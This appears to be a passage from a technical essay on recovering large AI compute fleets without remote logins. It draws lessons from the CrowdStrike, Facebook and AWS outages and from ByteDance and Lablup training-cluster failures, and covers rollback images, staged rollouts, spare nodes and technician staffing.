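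When a job hangs, ByteDance's system compares what the machines were doing and, without first diagnosing the fault, removes the whole group containing those that behaved differently, even though typically only one or two machines in a group of eight are faulty. In one case it replaced six machines and restarted the job. Staff then needed several days of tests to establish that two of the six had defective GPUs. Even an engineer with shell access would probably have taken far longer to find those two than the system took to replace all six.

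Automatic restarting doesn't always work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a training cluster of 63 nodes, three of them spares. In 12 cases the software repeatedly restarted a failed job, making 73 attempts in all, but only four cases ended in success. Manual recovery succeeded less often, at 12.5%, and had a median downtime of 3.3 hours, against 1.9 hours for the automatic restarts. Twelve cases are too few to prove that automation is better, and the staff may have handled harder faults.

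Some teams have no automatic restarts. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that the developers of the Salamandra language models had to resubmit their training job by hand after every error. But resubmitting a job takes only a command to the scheduling program, and a design without remote login can still allow this.

At the rate Meta reported, a fleet of 10,000 nodes with eight GPUs each would have about 38 unexpected failures a day. Even if every failure required a 30-minute visit from a technician, the visits would take only 19 hours of work a day. Keeping four technicians on duty at all times would provide 96 hours, so they could easily keep up.

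### When an update breaks every machine

The same four technicians could not cope with a fault across the whole fleet, and a single update can quickly cause one. On 19 July 2024 the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a new file of rules for detecting attacks. The rules called for 21 inputs, but the program that read them received only 20, and it crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's tests missed the mismatch partly because they accepted any value for the 21st input.

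Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The times given in Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* indicate that all of them had been online at some point during the same 78 minutes.

The repair was easy but slow. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand unless administrators could automate it.

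CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs that run on customers' machines, were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Because those percentages include machines that never crashed, the share of crashed machines not yet repaired on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

An ordinary remote login is little use on a machine that crashes as it starts, because the login program may never run. During the CrowdStrike outage, an engineer could have used the remote screen and keyboard provided by a server's BMC to reach safe mode. The outage is therefore a better argument for keeping remote control of how a machine starts than for keeping SSH. It is weaker evidence of how long an AI operator would need to recover, since the affected machines belonged to many organisations and had different settings and administrators. An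 operator with thousands of nearly identical nodes can prepare one remedy for all of them.

### Returning to the previous version

A no-login node can undo a bad update by itself if it keeps two signed system images. It installs the new image beside the old one and starts it on trial. If the new image doesn't report that it is working before a deadline, such as ten minutes, a timer outside the operating system restarts the node from the old image. If the timer fails, an engineer can trigger the same restart through the BMC.

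Rolling back a failed update requires the old release to keep its access to the model's key until the new one has been shown to work, which is risky if the old release has a known security flaw. Some firmware updates can't be undone because the manufacturer blocks a return to older versions.

If remote recovery fails completely, technicians have to visit the nodes. The table shows how long repairs would take in a fleet of 10,000 nodes, assuming each node takes 30 minutes and four technicians are on duty around the clock. Some secure sites may require technicians to work in pairs, which would double the time.

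| Nodes to repair | Technicians work alone | Technicians work in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 nodes) | 100 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 12.5 hours | 100 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25 hours |
| All 10,000 | 10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 1,250 hours (52 days) | 10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 2,500 hours (104 days) |

The operator would need about 210 technicians, or 420 if they work in pairs, to repair the whole fleet within a day. If engineers can instead restart 500 nodes at a time from the old image, and each batch takes ten minutes, they can restore all 10,000 in three hours and 20 minutes. An operator can therefore recover from a fleet-wide failure without logins, but only if it has a remote command that starts a known good image. In an isolated design, staff would send that command from inside the secured site.

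### What a staged rollout prevents

CrowdStrike concluded from its analysis that it should release such files in stages. It now tests each one on a small group of machines, then widens the release gradually, waiting at each stage to see whether problems appear. It also lets customers choose when and where to install the files. CrowdStrike built this channel to respond quickly to new attacks, so staging the releases slows that response.

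An AI operator might install a release on 1% of its 10,000 nodes, then 10%, then 50%, then all of them, waiting a day between steps. If the release stops every node it reaches, the operator loses 100 nodes instead of 10,000. If technicians have to repair the nodes by hand, they finish in 12.5 hours instead of 52 days.

The same schedule delays good updates. Half the fleet gets the release only after three days, and the average node waits about 2.4 days. If the release fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using, they can keep attacking each node until it is updated. This conflict comes up regularly. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running, lists urgent security patches among the reasons AI hardware needs frequent maintenance.

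Waiting an hour between steps instead of a day would cut the average delay to about 2.4 hours. But if the release had a memory leak that stopped a node after six hours, the operator would discover the fault only when the first nodes failed. By then every node would have the release, because the rollout would finish in three hours, and the remaining nodes would fail soon after.

A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If a fault stops one node in 500, the chance that it stops at least one of the first 100 is:

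- 1 − 0.998^100 = 18%

However, that fault would stop only about 20 nodes across the fleet, and four technicians could repair those in 2.5 hours. Faults that need time or scale to appear are much more dangerous. When Lablup and its partners used about 60 nodes, they found a storage bottleneck that hadn't appeared in tests on two to four nodes. A fault like that could go unnoticed in the first stages and stop the service at the last one.

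Operators can reduce the conflict by releasing small security fixes on a fast schedule and everything else on a slow one. They can also switch off the vulnerable feature while they wait for a fix, if the software has a setting for that. The fast schedule needs a strict definition because engineers under pressure may be tempted to label an ordinary release as urgent.

### Facebook's lost network

Restarting nodes remotely works only while the management system can reach them. On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its connection to all its data centres at once. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins the data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone, and Facebook's tool for checking such commands failed to block it because of a bug.

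Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, then stopped announcing their own locations to the internet, as they do whenever they can't reach the data centres, so nobody outside could find Facebook's services. According to Facebook (2021), its engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the ordinary network or the separate out-of-band one, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they normally used to investigate outages.

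Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees also couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security login. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

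Facebook had remote access, but the networks it relied on were down. An emergency login that used the same networks would have failed too. The outage therefore supports having a recovery path that doesn't depend on the main network. It also shows that physical security can lengthen an outage when everyone has to come to the site in person. It doesn't show how long a service without remote login would take to recover, because Facebook's service had remote login and the company didn't say how much of the six hours went on travel, entry and repair. Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure still considered the slower recovery "worth it" for better security on ordinary days.

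### AWS's faulty automation

AWS's outage in October 2025 is a stronger argument for letting people intervene, because the automation caused the failure and then couldn't repair it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program plans which addresses the domain name of DynamoDB, an AWS database, should point to, and three copies of a second program apply those plans.

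Late on 19 October, one copy in AWS's Northern Virginia region fell far behind and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy was deleting old plans at that moment, and it deleted the one now in use. The database's name then led to no address, and no copy could install a new plan. Staff identified the problem after 50 minutes and had to correct it by hand. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

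When the database came back, a second system failed. The program that manages EC2's physical servers had lost its current record of many of them. It tried to register them again, but there were so many that the registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m.

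Other automatic remedies made matters worse. Health checks removed load-balancing machines that were working properly, so engineers switched off the automatic failover. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, tried to replace some of its machines but couldn't launch new ones. AWS says the main event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. Its staff finished restoring the affected Redshift clusters early the next morning.

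A list of commands written in advance might not have covered this sequence, but an operator could provide a fixed command for each repair AWS describes: correcting a DNS record, limiting incoming work, restarting machines and switching off an automatic check. AWS doesn't say whether anyone opened a shell. EC2's hosts run on Nitro, which AWS says nobody can log in to, and the virtual machines already running on EC2 stayed healthy. The failures were in the management systems around them, which AWS doesn't describe as no-login. The outage is therefore good evidence that staff need wide powers over the management systems, but it provides little evidence about whether they need shells on the nodes that hold users' data.

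### A separate way back

An AI service with key release could fail in a similar way, because a node that restarts while the key service is down can't decrypt the model. A program that automatically restarts slow nodes could then disable them one by one, turning a small fault into a complete outage. The operator should set the program to stop restarting nodes as soon as the key service fails, so that nodes with the model already in memory can keep answering users.

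AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity its load balancer can remove when health checks fail. An operator without remote login could put a similar limit on all its automatic remedies. For example, the system might take up to 2% of the fleet out of service in an hour by itself, but need a person's approval for more.

The operator also needs a second path to the nodes that doesn't share the main path's weaknesses. It should have its own network equipment, use fixed addresses instead of DNS, and check staff credentials without the company's usual login system. Each site should store the last good release and a copy of the network settings. The second path can carry the same fixed commands as the main one, so it doesn't need a shell, but it needs equally strong protection.

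When everything else fails, somebody has to enter the building. The operator should make sure the doors can open without the main network and the people on duty have permission to work on the equipment. Facebook had long run "storm" drills to practise for large failures. The drills had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, but they did help it restart safely. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have caused new failures, so engineers brought services back gradually.

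### Spare machines, staff and slower fixes

Recovery without logins depends on having enough spare machines. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance keeps four spares ready, enough to cover 99% of the cases its failure model predicts. Lablup's cluster had three spares among 63 nodes. Small fleets generally need a larger share of spares because a few simultaneous failures can use them all up. A fleet of 10,000 nodes would have about 39 spares at ByteDance's ratio and about 476 at Lablup's. At a hypothetical price of $500,000 per node, those spares would cost roughly $20 million or $238 million.

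Spare machines don't help if they have installed the same bad update as the machines they would replace. An operator could keep some spares on the previous release until a rollout is complete. ByteDance's four spares would not be enough if a failed network switch disconnected 32 machines, a case that Wan and colleagues also tested.

Staff are another cost. Keeping four technicians on duty at all times takes 672 working hours a week, or about 17 full-time employees before holidays and sickness. A company that allows remote logins also needs technicians, because broken accelerators have to be replaced on site. Removing logins therefore adds only the cost of the extra staff needed for faults that an engineer could otherwise have fixed remotely.

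The automation also takes a lot of work. The main parts of ByteDance's system come to about 40,000 lines of code. Tools like this can themselves cause faults. One of ByteDance's diagnostic programs accidentally removed a setting that controlled the GPUs' speed, which slowed training.

Some fixes will take longer without remote login. ByteDance can change the training code on 1,024 machines in about a minute by leaving the rest of their software in place, compared with nearly 13 minutes if it restarts the whole job. A node that has to start from a newly approved image can't use this shortcut. Returning to an old release avoids most of the wait for review and signing, but it doesn't help if the old release has the same fault.

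### Counting when a shell was necessary

Nobody has published enough data to say how much longer outages last without remote logins. AWS promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, so a two-hour fault on a few hundred Nitro hosts would probably never appear in one. Apple and Google don't appear to have published recovery times for their private AI services, or how often technicians have to visit the nodes. Operators that keep emergency access could provide a comparison, but no public figures show how often an emergency shell ended an outage that predefined commands could not.

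These operators could find out whether they can recover without remote login before changing anyone's access. They already record their emergency sessions, so independent engineers could identify which of the last 100 outages involved somebody using a shell. For each one, the engineers would judge whether a restart, an older release or a fixed command could have done the same job, and estimate how much longer it would have taken.

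However, reviewers who already know the answer can easily think of the right command. It would be fairer to fix the list of commands at the start of a year and count how many of that year's outages those commands could have ended. If a shell was necessary in only one outage out of 100, and saved an hour, most operators would have little reason to keep it. If it was necessary in 20, removing it would make recovery much harder.

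Failures of the management system are too rare to count in this way, so operators would have to stage them. They could cut one site off from the main network and ask one team to restore it using only the fixed commands and the people in the building. Another team would face the same failure with an emergency shell on a separate network. The operators should vary the fault and have the teams switch methods between rounds, so that neither team does better because it has seen the problem before.
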